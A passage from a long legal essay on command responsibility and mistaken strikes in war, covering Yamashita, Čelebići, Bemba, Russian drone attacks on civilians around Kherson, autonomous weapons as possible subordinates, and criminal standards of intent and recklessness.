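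Symmetry does seem to affect what happens after a strike. Ukraine governs Kherson, so its police can collect fragments and its prosecutors can interview survivors within days. Foreign investigators can also visit and compare the evidence with videos Russian units have posted online. Mir Azad, by contrast, had to cross Waziristan to find someone who would write down his cousins' names. The prosecutors in Kherson still cannot arrest a pilot across the river, and Russia has shown little interest in making such arrests itself.

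## When commanders answer for the crimes of subordinates

If a drone pilot murders civilians and his commander knew or should have known but did nothing to stop or punish him, command responsibility can make the commander criminally liable too. The commander need not have wanted the killings or been near them.

Ordering a crime and failing to prevent one are separate grounds of liability. If a pilot kills a cyclist he can see is a civilian, and his commander had told him to attack anyone on the road, she is liable for her order. If she gave no such order but had watched three earlier videos of him doing the same thing and let him keep flying, she may be liable for her omission. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that when a court could convict on both grounds for the same conduct, it convicts on the direct ground, here the order, and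 treats the commander's position as a reason for a heavier sentence. Liability for omission matters most when nobody can find an order. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) calls it a "fall-back" option for prosecutors who struggle to prove that a leader took a direct part.

### General Yamashita

In October 1944 General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines. Over the following months Japanese forces killed tens of thousands of civilians there, many of them in Manila in February 1945. An American military commission tried Yamashita in Manila that autumn. He was charged with failing to control his troops and so permitting their atrocities, but not with ordering any killing.

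Yamashita said he had known nothing of the massacres. He had been in the mountains far to the north, American attacks had broken his communications, and he had ordered his troops to leave Manila. Many of the killers there were sailors over whom he had little practical control. The commission convicted him on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to hang. It reasoned that a commander may be criminally liable when murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and stop them.

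In February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to intervene in the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita. The majority held that a commander had to take whatever measures were within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. It did not review the evidence about what Yamashita knew. Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with taking part in the crimes, ordering them or even knowing of them. He also objected that the Americans were condemning Yamashita for disorganisation they had caused. The army hanged Yamashita later that month.

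Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission convicted Yamashita because it thought he must have known of such widespread crimes or because it thought his position was enough to make him liable. If position is enough, a general whose radios fail is liable for whatever his troops do next. In 1948 the American judges who tried senior German officers at Nuremberg in the High Command Case required a personal dereliction of duty for a conviction, and later law has followed them.

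The First Additional Protocol of 1977 put a version of command responsibility into a treaty. Under Article 86, superiors can be held responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that he was committing or about to commit it, and they failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches, and teach their troops the rules. If these articles had applied in 1945, Yamashita's trial would have had to focus on which reports reached him in the mountains.

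### Čelebići and effective control

In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb prisoners in a camp at Čelebići in central Bosnia, where guards killed, tortured and raped some of them. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide who was the guards' superior in a force with few settled ranks.

In November 1998, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Zdravko Mucić as a superior for crimes committed by guards at the Čelebići prison camp. Nobody could produce a formal appointment, but he ran the camp and had real authority over the guards. The judges convicted his deputy, Hazim Delić, of killing and raping prisoners himself, but not as a superior. The guards may have followed him out of fear, which did not prove that he had the power to prevent or punish their crimes. The judges acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated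 military supplies and later commanded a formation in the area, because he had no command over the camp.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank creates only a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have considered whether the accused could give orders and whether troops obeyed them, whether he could discipline or remove people, and whether he could send forces into battle and withdraw them. Ignored orders and a broken chain of command count against control. Even strong influence is not enough. Two people can have effective control over the same unit at once.

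In a drone unit, an investigator could ask who can ground a pilot or have him arrested. A technician who sits beside the pilots every day may influence them more than their colonel does, but if only the colonel can take them off duty, the technician is in much the same position as Delić.

### What a commander should have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, requires military commanders to do more to find out about their subordinates' crimes than the ICTY did. It is more lenient towards civilian superiors.

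| Standard | Who it covers | What prosecutors must prove, short of actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ICTY: "had reason to know" | Military and civilian superiors | Information available to the superior gave warning of the crimes |
| Article 28: "should have known" | Military commanders | A reasonable commander in that position would have found out |
| Article 28: "consciously disregarded" | Civilian superiors | The superior ignored information that clearly indicated the crimes |

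Suppose a battalion's drones record every attack. A commander who receives the recordings each evening but never opens them has reason to know what they show, because the information is available to him. The ICTY would probably have acquitted a commander who never arranged for anyone to collect the recordings, unless some other warning had reached him, because it did not punish superiors merely for failing to look for information. Under Article 28, that second commander should have known, since a reasonable commander would want to see what his pilots were attacking.

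Suppose the pilots work for a civilian agency, whose director hears a rumour that they shoot at cars. A rumour does not clearly indicate a crime, so she is probably not liable for failing to follow it up. A military commander who heard the same rumour would be at greater risk of liability. For the director to be liable, the crimes must also concern activities within her effective responsibility and control.

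The ICC has not fully settled what "should have known" means. In 2009 the judges who confirmed the charges against the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba treated it as a form of negligence. The judges at his trial did not have to decide the point because they found that he actually knew of the crimes. A court can infer actual knowledge from the number of crimes, how long they went on, how similar they were and where the commander was at the time, but only if no other inference is reasonable.

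Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander is not guilty under a negligence standard if she looks for information, weighs it reasonably and still reaches the wrong conclusion. They do not accept technical ignorance as an excuse, since a reasonable commander learns what her weapons can and cannot do.

### Bemba and the remote commander

Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, an armed group. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 of its troops into the Central African Republic to help the president there fight a rebellion. They murdered, raped and looted before leaving the following March. Bemba directed them mostly from Congo. In March 2016 the trial judges convicted him of their crimes, the ICC's first conviction under Article 28. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

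Article 28 requires commanders to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power to prevent crimes, repress them, or refer them to authorities who can investigate and prosecute. A commander who could have stopped a massacre does not escape liability by punishing the killers afterwards. The trial judges suggested that commanders can try to prevent crimes by training their troops in the law of war, demanding reports, issuing orders against specific crimes, moving violent soldiers elsewhere or postponing an operation.

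Bemba had visited the troops and warned them against misconduct, set up inquiries, and had a few soldiers tried for looting. The trial judges considered this far too little and thought he had acted partly to protect his movement's reputation. They also found that he could have withdrawn the troops earlier.

In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a commander in one country to investigate crimes in another, where he depended on the local authorities. It also held that the trial judges had made too much of his motives and failed to deal properly with evidence that he had written to those authorities about the allegations. The majority said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

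Bemba's acquittal did not make distance a defence in itself, but prosecutors must identify measures that the commander could actually have taken from where he was, with the people and access he had. Bemba's troops and their victims were in a foreign country. The commander of a drone unit may likewise be unable to question victims across a front line, but the pilots, flight logs and recordings are usually on her own side. She would therefore find it much harder than Bemba did to argue that she could not investigate.

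### The disputed causal link

Under Article 28, a commander is responsible for crimes that subordinates committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly. The ICTY did not require a causal link, and ICC judges disagree about what "as a result of" means.

Suppose a pilot murders a civilian on Monday. His commander sees the video on Tuesday and does nothing, and on Friday the pilot murders another civilian. Her inaction cannot have caused Monday's death. If she could have grounded him, her inaction did cause Friday's death, because he would not have been flying. If she could have done no more than warn him, he might have fired anyway.

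The Bemba trial judges said it would be enough to prove that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had exercised control properly, but that the law does not require this much. Other judges in the case would have accepted a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes. Two appeals judges thought no causal link was necessary. The appeal did not settle the matter because the majority acquitted Bemba on a separate issue, the measures he had taken.

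The judges' disagreement reflects an older one about what the commander is guilty of. In 2005, in a case against the Bosnian commander Sefer Halilović, ICTY judges held that a commander answers for his own failure to act, not as though he had committed the crime himself. His responsibility is proportional to the gravity of what his subordinates did. On this view, failing to punish Monday's murder is a wrong in itself, even though it did not cause the murder. Article 28, however, makes commanders responsible for the crimes themselves. According to a commentary that Spadaro cites, most judges and scholars accept that reading of the current law. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the ICTY's approach because they think people should be blamed only for their own omissions.

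### A drone crew and its commander

In a hypothetical case, an operator is flying a drone with the terminal guidance described earlier while his battalion commander is asleep. The operator sees a minibus letting passengers off at a stop, recognises them as civilians and marks the bus on his screen. The radio link then fails, and the software steers the drone into the bus. The operator is guilty of attacking civilians because he chose the target and knew it was civilian.

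| Element | Question about the commander | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Could she ground the operator or have him arrested? | Duty rosters, earlier punishments |
| Knowledge | Did she know about similar attacks, or would a reasonable commander have found out? | Recordings, strike logs, complaints |
| Failure to act | Did she leave him on duty, or fail to report the attack afterwards? | Her orders before and after |
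| Causal link | Would he have been at the controls if she had acted earlier? | Dates of earlier attacks and warnings |

The commander could not have stopped this attack in flight. If she is liable, it is for letting the operator fly after earlier warnings, or for failing to report the attack when she learned of it in the morning. When a weapon is harder to stop after release, a case against a commander will depend more on what the commander did before release.

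Semi-autonomous weapons can also make it easier to prove what a commander knew. Soldiers who shoot a family in a village may leave no record, whereas a drone often records what its operator saw. If the recording reached the commander's headquarters, prosecutors can ask who opened it. They would also need to establish that the pictures were clear enough for her to recognise civilians, and those taken over Uruzgan often were not.

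An operator who attacks a minibus honestly believing that it is carrying soldiers has probably committed no war crime, so his commander has none to answer for, however badly she trained him. Generals could reprimand officers over the Uruzgan strike, but without a finding that someone had committed a crime, there was no basis for command responsibility. The doctrine is much better suited to forces whose members kill civilians deliberately than to forces that kill them through bad staff work.

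### What counts as notice

A commander has notice when she has enough information to suspect crimes and investigate further. She does not need to know the victims' names or which pilot was flying.

| What reaches the commander | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| In a test, the drone's software follows a bus instead of an armoured vehicle | Ban its use near civilian traffic until engineers fix it, and tell the operators why |
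| A recording shows a pilot attacking a cyclist | Take the pilot off duty, keep the recording and refer the case to investigators |
| An operator complains that colleagues are hunting ambulances | Question the crews and check their recordings |
| A newspaper or the UN reports attacks on a certain road | Compare the dates and places with the flight logs |

Charlton's protest to Salmond over the bombing in Iraq would have been notice of this kind if the law of the time had treated the raids as crimes. An operator's complaint is particularly useful because it comes from someone inside the unit. The commander does not have to believe the complaint, which may be mistaken or malicious, but she has to investigate it.

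A failed test differs from the other examples because it is a warning about a dangerous weapon rather than a criminal. Spadaro thinks that the first time an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, its operator may lack the state of mind needed for a war crime, in which case his superior is not liable either. After that, both have been warned, and if the operator keeps using the faulty weapon with the required state of mind, the superior can be liable if she knows or should know this and fails to stop him. To be safe, she may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers fix it.

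A commander may recognise a fault that individual operators miss. If a seeker locks on to the wrong vehicle in one attack out of twenty, an operator who has used it twice will probably have seen nothing unusual. If a commander's crews have made 40 such attacks, there is an 87% chance of at least one error, and the expected number is two. But she will learn of these errors only if someone records them and the records reach her, unlike the analyst's note about the Minab site.

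Courts have generally refused to convict a new commander for failing to punish crimes from before she took over, because she had no control over the perpetrators when they committed them. Buchan and Tsagourias think this defeats the purpose of the doctrine. Even under the courts' approach, a new commander who learns that one of her pilots has murdered civilians and leaves him on duty may be liable if he murders again.

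### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon, a program that chooses its own targets in computer networks, can be a commander's subordinate. In their view, a soldier is a subordinate because he acts within an organised system in which a commander gives instructions, receives information and corrects what goes wrong, and an autonomous weapon can act within the same kind of system. If its commander can confine it to certain networks, monitor it, change its instructions or withdraw it, she can have effective control over it.

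How much control a commander has over a weapon depends on its design and the circumstances. Stuxnet, for example, was a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside. A commander's control over such a weapon is doubtful. If a weapon pursued a goal of its own outside the commander's instructions, some scholars would not hold the commander liable under the doctrine of command responsibility.

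They also have to explain how a weapon can commit a crime, because crimes normally require a mental element. They suggest that a machine could have one, in that it can detect circumstances and predict the effects of its actions. But they rely more on the argument that a prohibited act, such as attacking civilians, is enough without a mental element. A soldier with a severe mental impairment who kills civilians may have an excuse, but a commander who could have stopped him is still liable. Commanders must also act before a crime is complete, and sometimes before anyone has identified the perpetrators. In such a case, a court can hardly have established what each perpetrator was thinking.

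Spadaro rejects both steps. She points out that a commander can limit, redirect and withdraw any weapon, yet other weapons are not called subordinates. Effective control over people includes the ability to punish them or send them to a prosecutor, which no commander can do to a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that "repress" is a broad word, and that a commander can repress a weapon's crimes by repairing it or taking it out of service. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming a weapon serves any of the purposes of punishment. She also thinks the impaired soldier is a poor comparison, because people are excused only in exceptional cases, while a machine can never form a guilty mind.

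Spadaro's reading fits the present law better. Article 28 covers crimes within the ICC's jurisdiction, and the court can try only human beings. The example of the impaired soldier shows that a commander can be liable when a particular subordinate has an excuse, but it does not show that the doctrine can apply without a human subordinate. Under her reading, however, a commander might field an autonomous weapon after repeated warnings and escape command responsibility because no operator had a guilty mind. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the commander herself committed a crime by using it. Spadaro would rather ensure that someone has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible, so that their superiors can be responsible too.

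This dispute matters less for semi-autonomous weapons, because a person has selected the target. It could still arise if a swarm sent after a formation of tanks attacked a line of tractors that nobody had selected. Buchan and Tsagourias could treat the drones as the commander's subordinates. Spadaro would look for a person who had sent them knowing what they would do. All three would advise the commander to take much the same precautions: testing the weapon, training the operators, limiting where and for how long it can fly, and withdrawing it when it goes wrong.

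### The commanders of the Kherson drone units

The attacks on civilians around Kherson are much more like the cases for which judges developed the doctrine of command responsibility. The operators watched live video and could see whom they were attacking. In September 2024 a drone followed a 23-year-old woman cycling towards the centre of Kherson and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. A Russian Telegram channel posted the video and boasted that the drone had "eliminated" her with precision.

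In *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that such channels had credited many of the attacks to drone units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its "Dnepr" Group of Forces. The Commission confirmed that both were operating in Kherson province and identified some of their commanders, but did not name them in the paper. It knew of no steps the Russian authorities had taken to stop the attacks, and it called on Russia to hold commanders and other superiors accountable.

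By October the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) had traced similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro, in three provinces. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. The Commission had identified individual operators and found that their units all belonged to the "Dnepr" Group under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. He reports to General Valery Gerasimov, who commands all Russian troops in Ukraine. The Commission concluded that the units had acted under a coordinated policy to drive civilians out, and added forcible transfer to the crimes against humanity it had already found.

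The Commission did not decide whether Teplinsky or Gerasimov was personally guilty, but its evidence bears on each element. Both generals have formal authority over the units. In July 2025 Teplinsky told Russia's defence minister about a control system that let his forces use drones "according to a unified plan" and track their use. If the system works as he described, it is evidence that he could direct the units, and perhaps that he could find out what they were attacking. Prosecutors would still need to know what information it collected and who saw it.

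The number of attacks and the months over which they continued also suggest that commanders knew about them, as do hundreds of public videos. One of the channels that posted the videos had more than 50,000 subscribers and was registered with the Russian communications regulator. The Commission's May 2025 paper gave Russian commanders further warning, if it reached them. Russia does not recognise the Commission and left 35 of its written requests unanswered, but a commander can be on notice to check a report's conclusions without accepting them. Because the attacks continued after May, prosecutors could more easily argue that commanders' inaction had allowed later killings.

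The measures that commanders took are harder to establish. The Commission had no information that anyone had tried to stop the crimes, but a Russian commander might have punished a pilot in secret. The Bemba acquittal suggests that a court would examine any evidence of such measures closely. Teplinsky would have trouble claiming the same practical difficulties as Bemba, however, because the drone units had cameras and were based on the river bank that Russia controlled.

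If the attacks followed a policy, some commanders may be guilty of ordering or planning them, which is more serious than failing to stop them. Prosecutors could pursue both theories until they knew whether orders existed. Command responsibility would be more useful against an officer who had no part in the policy but controlled a unit that carried it out.

The civilian standard could matter for Volodymyr Saldo, whom Russia installed as governor of the occupied part of Kherson province. According to the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, he posted about handing drones to soldiers on the left bank and advertised for recruits to a drone unit. Supplying a unit does not show that he could discipline its pilots, so he may have no more control over them than Delalić had over the guards at Čelebići. Prosecutors seeking to charge him would probably do better to investigate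 whether he knowingly assisted the attacks.

The Commission's evidence is partly one-sided because Russia refused it access. The Commission tried to investigate Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians on the occupied bank but could not reach a conclusion. The residents it interviewed had left the area and had not witnessed such attacks.

Neither of the Commission's two reports mentions a prosecution of any operator or commander for the drone attacks. In June 2024 the ICC did issue an arrest warrant for Gerasimov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network in 2022 and 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he was responsible for committing or ordering crimes, or for failing to exercise proper control over his forces. The ICC does not hold trials without the accused present, so it could try him only if he surrendered or another country arrested him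 and handed him over.

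## Whether a mistaken strike can be a war crime

The drone pilots around Kherson could see that they were attacking civilians. The people behind the strikes in Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab seem mostly to have thought they were attacking fighters or a naval base. Such errors account for much of the civilian harm in American campaigns. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Heller thinks the deliberate killing of civilians is also common, and these estimates do not apply to forces that do it.

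An honest mistake about the target usually prevents a court from convicting the operator of a war crime. The commander then can't be convicted under command responsibility either because, as Crootof (2016) points out in *War Torts*, there was no underlying crime to prevent.

Oddly, this means that a military commander can be convicted for carelessness about her operator's crimes but not about her own targets. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, she can be guilty because she should have known that her operator was murdering civilians. But if she and the operator both carelessly mistake a clinic for an ammunition store, neither is guilty.

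### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the default mental element for crimes at the ICC is intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. She has knowledge of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists. An operator who bombs a clinic nearly always means to destroy the building. If he does so by mistake, he is unaware that it is a clinic.

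Article 30 does not mention recklessness, and ICC judges at first disagreed about whether it could count as intent. In 2007 the judges who confirmed the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that someone who foresees a substantial risk and reconciles himself to it can act with intent. Two years later the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba rejected that reading. They reasoned that someone who thinks a result may occur is not aware that it will. In 2014 the judges in Lubanga's appeal required "virtual certainty", which excludes recklessness.

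The crimes closest to a mistaken strike are even harder to prove, because Article 8 covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or hospitals. Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that such crimes require direct intent, meaning that the attacker must aim at civilians and that expecting to hit some is not enough. A separate crime covers attacks that cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but the attacker must know the harm will follow.

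The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) used a broader standard. Under the First Additional Protocol, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, which Crootof quotes, a person acts wilfully even if he is not certain of a result, as long as he accepts that it may happen. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, which means acting without thinking about the consequences.

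The ICTY adopted this reading in December 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough. They also said prosecutors must prove the attacker was aware, or should have been aware, that the victims were civilians. In doubtful cases, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. The phrase "should have been aware" is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of negligence, and a later court could rely on either statement.

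The case is also a weak precedent for honest errors. Galić's troops had shelled and sniped at civilians for nearly two years, including people at funerals and in queues for water, so the judges did not have to decide how much doubt about a target makes a mistaken strike reckless.

The ICTY closed in 2017, and its rulings do not bind the ICC. National courts may still follow them, and Heller accepts that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the ICC, so their soldiers are more likely to be tried in their own countries' courts, if they are tried at all.

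### What counts as a mistake of fact

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The mistake need not be reasonable. Heller's examples include a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance he mistakes for a tank, and a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he thinks they are Taliban. Heller concludes that neither has committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent.

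An unreasonable belief is still harder to prove than a reasonable one. If the ambulance was white, carried a red cross and stood 50 metres away in daylight, judges may not believe that the soldier took it for a tank.

Heller also writes that an honest mistake negates any subjective mental state, which seems too broad. A soldier may honestly think that a vehicle is probably a tank and still realise that it could be an ambulance. He does not know that it is an ambulance, but he is aware of the risk, and if he has no good reason to take it, he is reckless. Heller's conclusion holds for a soldier who has no real doubt.

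Even someone who sincerely mistakes a civilian target for a military one may be convicted of murder under national law. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile had shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The judges accepted that the missile crew might have taken the airliner for a military aircraft. But the men did not belong to a force whose members had a legal right to take part in the fighting, so they had no right to shoot down a military aircraft either. A soldier in a regular army normally has that right, so the same mistake would give him a much stronger defence.

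### The duty to verify

Failing to take feasible steps to verify a target breaches Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, but it is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute or a grave breach of the protocol.

Whether an attacker has breached the duty to check a target depends mainly on what he did, while his criminal liability depends largely on what he was thinking. A crew who bomb an unidentified building without making an easy check breach the duty even if the building turns out to be a barracks. A crew who make every feasible check and still destroy a clinic may not have breached any duty.

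It is less clear whether an honest and reasonable mistake also violates the rule of distinction. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines villagers, carrying machetes for protection, who flee from an armed group towards a foreign army's base after dark. An automated system flags them as a threat. They ignore lights and audio warnings, human sentries wrongly confirm that they are hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Assuming that no other check was feasible, Pacholska thinks it is defensible that the army has not violated the law of war.

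Some scholars disagree, because the protocol forbids attacks on civilians without mentioning the attacker's state of mind. Pacholska concedes that there is little case law. She relies on a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a British judgment of 2017, and the official positions of the United States, Israel and New Zealand, all of which interpret the rule as requiring some intent. The three governments have active or allied armed forces, so they are not a neutral sample, but she found no apparent state practice to the contrary.

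### A clinic on the target list

Suppose software at a headquarters flags 50 buildings as possible ammunition stores. An operator opens the file on one of them, sees nothing wrong and approves it. His commander authorises strikes on the whole list. The building turns out to be a clinic that no fighters were using, and the bomb kills 12 patients and nurses.

| What they knew | ICC: intent and knowledge | ICTY: "wilfully" | Duty to verify |
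|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that cast doubt on the file | Neither is guilty | Neither is guilty if the file was believable | Breach if they skipped a feasible check |
| About one proposal in ten is wrong | Probably neither is guilty | Either may be guilty if the risk was unjustified | Breach if they had time to check |
| The commander ignored a warning about this building | She is guilty if she believed it | She is probably guilty, and he is not | Breach unless nobody could have checked |

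In the first version, the answer to the verification question depends on facts unrelated to anyone's guilt. If the clinic had appeared on a public map for years and looking it up would have taken five minutes, whoever planned the attack should have checked. If it had moved into an unmarked warehouse the previous night, there may have been no feasible way to identify it.

In the second version, the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the building is an ammunition store. That is far from virtual certainty that it is a clinic. But the commander approved all 50 buildings. If the errors are independent, the chance that every building is an ammunition store is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. On average, five will be something else. She is therefore almost certain that the list contains at least one mistake, although she does not know which buildings are wrong.

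A prosecutor could argue that she knew she would destroy non-military buildings in the ordinary course of events. This argument would probably fail at the ICC, because she directed each strike at what she believed was an ammunition store. It would also apply to commanders of very accurate forces. A force that is right 99.9% of the time and strikes 5,000 targets has a 99.3% chance of making at least one mistake, and few people would call its commander a war criminal for that reason alone.

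The two commanders differ in how large a risk they ran and how easily they could have reduced it, and recklessness is the standard that takes account of both. One person could check all 50 buildings, at five minutes each, in a little over four hours. If nothing urgent depended on the strikes, it is hard to see what could justify skipping those checks. If the stores were supplying rockets about to hit a town, the commander might reasonably attack some of the stores at once. The operator's guilt could depend on a smaller detail, such as whether his superiors had told him that another office had already verified the list.

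In the third version, an analyst writes to the commander that the building became a clinic in the spring. She reads the message but does not forward it because she wants to finish the list by evening. If she believed the analyst, she knowingly ordered an attack on a clinic. She would be guilty for giving the order, so prosecutors would not need to rely on command responsibility. If she honestly thought the analyst was wrong, she lacked the knowledge that the ICC requires, though judges might infer from her silence that she believed him. Under the ICTY's standard, prosecutors would only have to prove that she recognised a serious risk and took it without good reason. The operator never saw the message and is not guilty under either standard.

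In October 2015, an American gunship crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. The attack killed 42 people. The military's investigators found violations of the law of war. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody for a war crime, and the general in charge of Central Command said that the term "war crime" typically applied to intentional acts. An ICTY judge would also have had to consider whether anyone doubted that the building was the right target and fired anyway.

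### Heller and Bo on human and machine error

Heller defends autonomous weapons against the objection that nobody may be punishable when one kills civilians by mistake. He replies that the same is true when soldiers kill civilians by mistake. If wind blows a bomb into a village, or dozens of civilians arrive at an ammunition depot while a rocket is in flight, the attacker has committed no crime. On his view, this gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make more unpunishable errors than soldiers do.

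Heller also thinks that prosecutors can benefit when many people contribute to a strike, because they need only one who knew enough. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers. The military officer who activated it did not know that it confused the uniforms, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller would acquit the military officer and convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

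It is doubtful that the programmer could be liable for aiding a crime, because aiding normally requires that someone else commit one, and in Heller's example the officer has not. Prosecutors would more plausibly argue that the programmer committed the crime himself, through an officer who did not know the facts. At least at the ICC, they would still have to prove more than that he knew of a defect.

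Bo replied in 2025 that a gap already exists but need not be permanent. She objects to treating human and machine errors as separate things to count and compare. People label a system's training data and choose the patterns it looks for, and the system then influences what its operator believes. Some of the operator's mistakes are what researchers call "forced errors", the inevitable result of defects elsewhere. She also asks how anyone could show that machines err less often than people when there are few reliable statistics on how often people err.

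Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how each person involved in a strike can excuse themselves. The targeting specialist thinks the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate on him, while the commander thinks she acted on good information. Software adds more people who can reason this way. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests that responsibility may sometimes be harder to apportion when a person and a machine make a decision jointly than when a person decides to deploy a fully autonomous weapon.

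In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers that whether decision-support systems help or mislead their users is an empirical question. He argues that automation bias does harm when the software is wrong, but that people can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. He does not return to accountability, so Bo's main point on that subject remains unanswered.

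Heller's position is largely right as a statement of current law. An honest false belief has the same legal effect whether it came from a person or a machine. The results in the table would therefore be the same if a human analyst had compiled the list with the clinic on it, provided the operator and commander had known the same things.

Bo is more persuasive about what prosecutors will be able to prove. Armies can test software on thousands of known buildings and calculate an error rate, which they seldom do for an analyst. A commander who has read that one in ten of the software's proposals is wrong knows of a specific risk. Heller himself says that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon that he knew had behaved unpredictably. Where recklessness is enough for guilt, better testing could therefore make machine-assisted errors easier to punish than human ones.

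But the engineer may know the error rate, the analyst may know that the records are old, and the commander may know only that the list is due by evening. None of them knows all three facts, though anyone who did would plainly be reckless. Heller's reply, that one knowing person is enough, does not cover this case.

### Making recklessness a crime

States could close part of the gap by making reckless attacks on civilians a crime where they are not already. This would cover commanders who ignored a warning, and perhaps those who relied on a system with a high error rate, without punishing anyone for an unforeseeable accident. Bo expects the law to move in this direction and focus on what risks a user could foresee and whether the people supervising a system failed to act.

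One objection to treating reckless strikes as war crimes is that they would carry the same name as deliberate murder. Crootof describes Jens David Ohlin's proposal for graduated offences, much as national laws distinguish manslaughter from murder. That seems sensible, since a commander who knowingly risks using a bad target list has done something quite different from a pilot who deliberately attacks cyclists.

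People who do not know about a risk cannot be reckless about it. If knowing a weapon's error rate can lead to a prison sentence, officers have a reason not to measure it, or to withhold the results from whoever approves targets. To prevent this, states would have to require testing and make sure that the results reach commanders and operators.

Bo also worries that courts will blame whoever is nearest. She cites research on aviation accidents which found that blame stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the clinic case, the operator would be the easiest person for prosecutors to identify because his name is on the approval, although his superiors set the deadline and bought the software.

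Some countries may not need to create new war crime offences. American military law already punishes dereliction of duty and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence. The military could have considered such charges after the Kunduz strike, so the lack of a prosecution does not show that the law prevented one.

### Military discipline and command accountability

According to the Red Cross commentary that Crootof quotes, failing to seek precise information should lead at least to disciplinary sanctions. An army can reprimand officers or remove them from command within weeks, without proof that anyone meant to kill civilians.

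James Kraska of the US Naval War College builds on this in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). He argues that commanders are directly accountable for the weapons they use, including those with AI, whether or not a subordinate has committed a crime. The navy has long treated captains this way. If a ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, he will often lose his command, because he was responsible for the watch, the training and the standing orders.

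In the clinic case, command accountability would let the military remove the commander for accepting a list nobody had checked, even if she knew nothing. It would give her a strong reason to ask where the software's records came from, but it could also be unfair. Pacholska doubts that a commander should face military justice when a complex weapon passes its legal review and then fails in conditions like those the army tested it in.

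The main weakness is that the armed forces decide whom to punish. The general in Afghanistan reprimanded officers over Uruzgan, but the Defense Secretary punished nobody over Kabul. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* notes that an organisation can also punish the wrong person, or let a soldier off with a verbal rebuke. Relieving a colonel of command may make it easier for the generals above her to leave the software and the deadlines unchanged.

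### State responsibility

A state is responsible for a strike if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations. The state is responsible for its armed forces even when soldiers exceed their orders. Pacholska stresses that the mental state of the people involved is in principle irrelevant, so the UN mission could make its finding on Minab without identifying a guilty officer.

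In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down Flight 17. The judges thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but they still found a violation of the right to life, partly because nobody had taken adequate steps to identify the target. The same mistake might have protected a regular soldier from a war crimes conviction.

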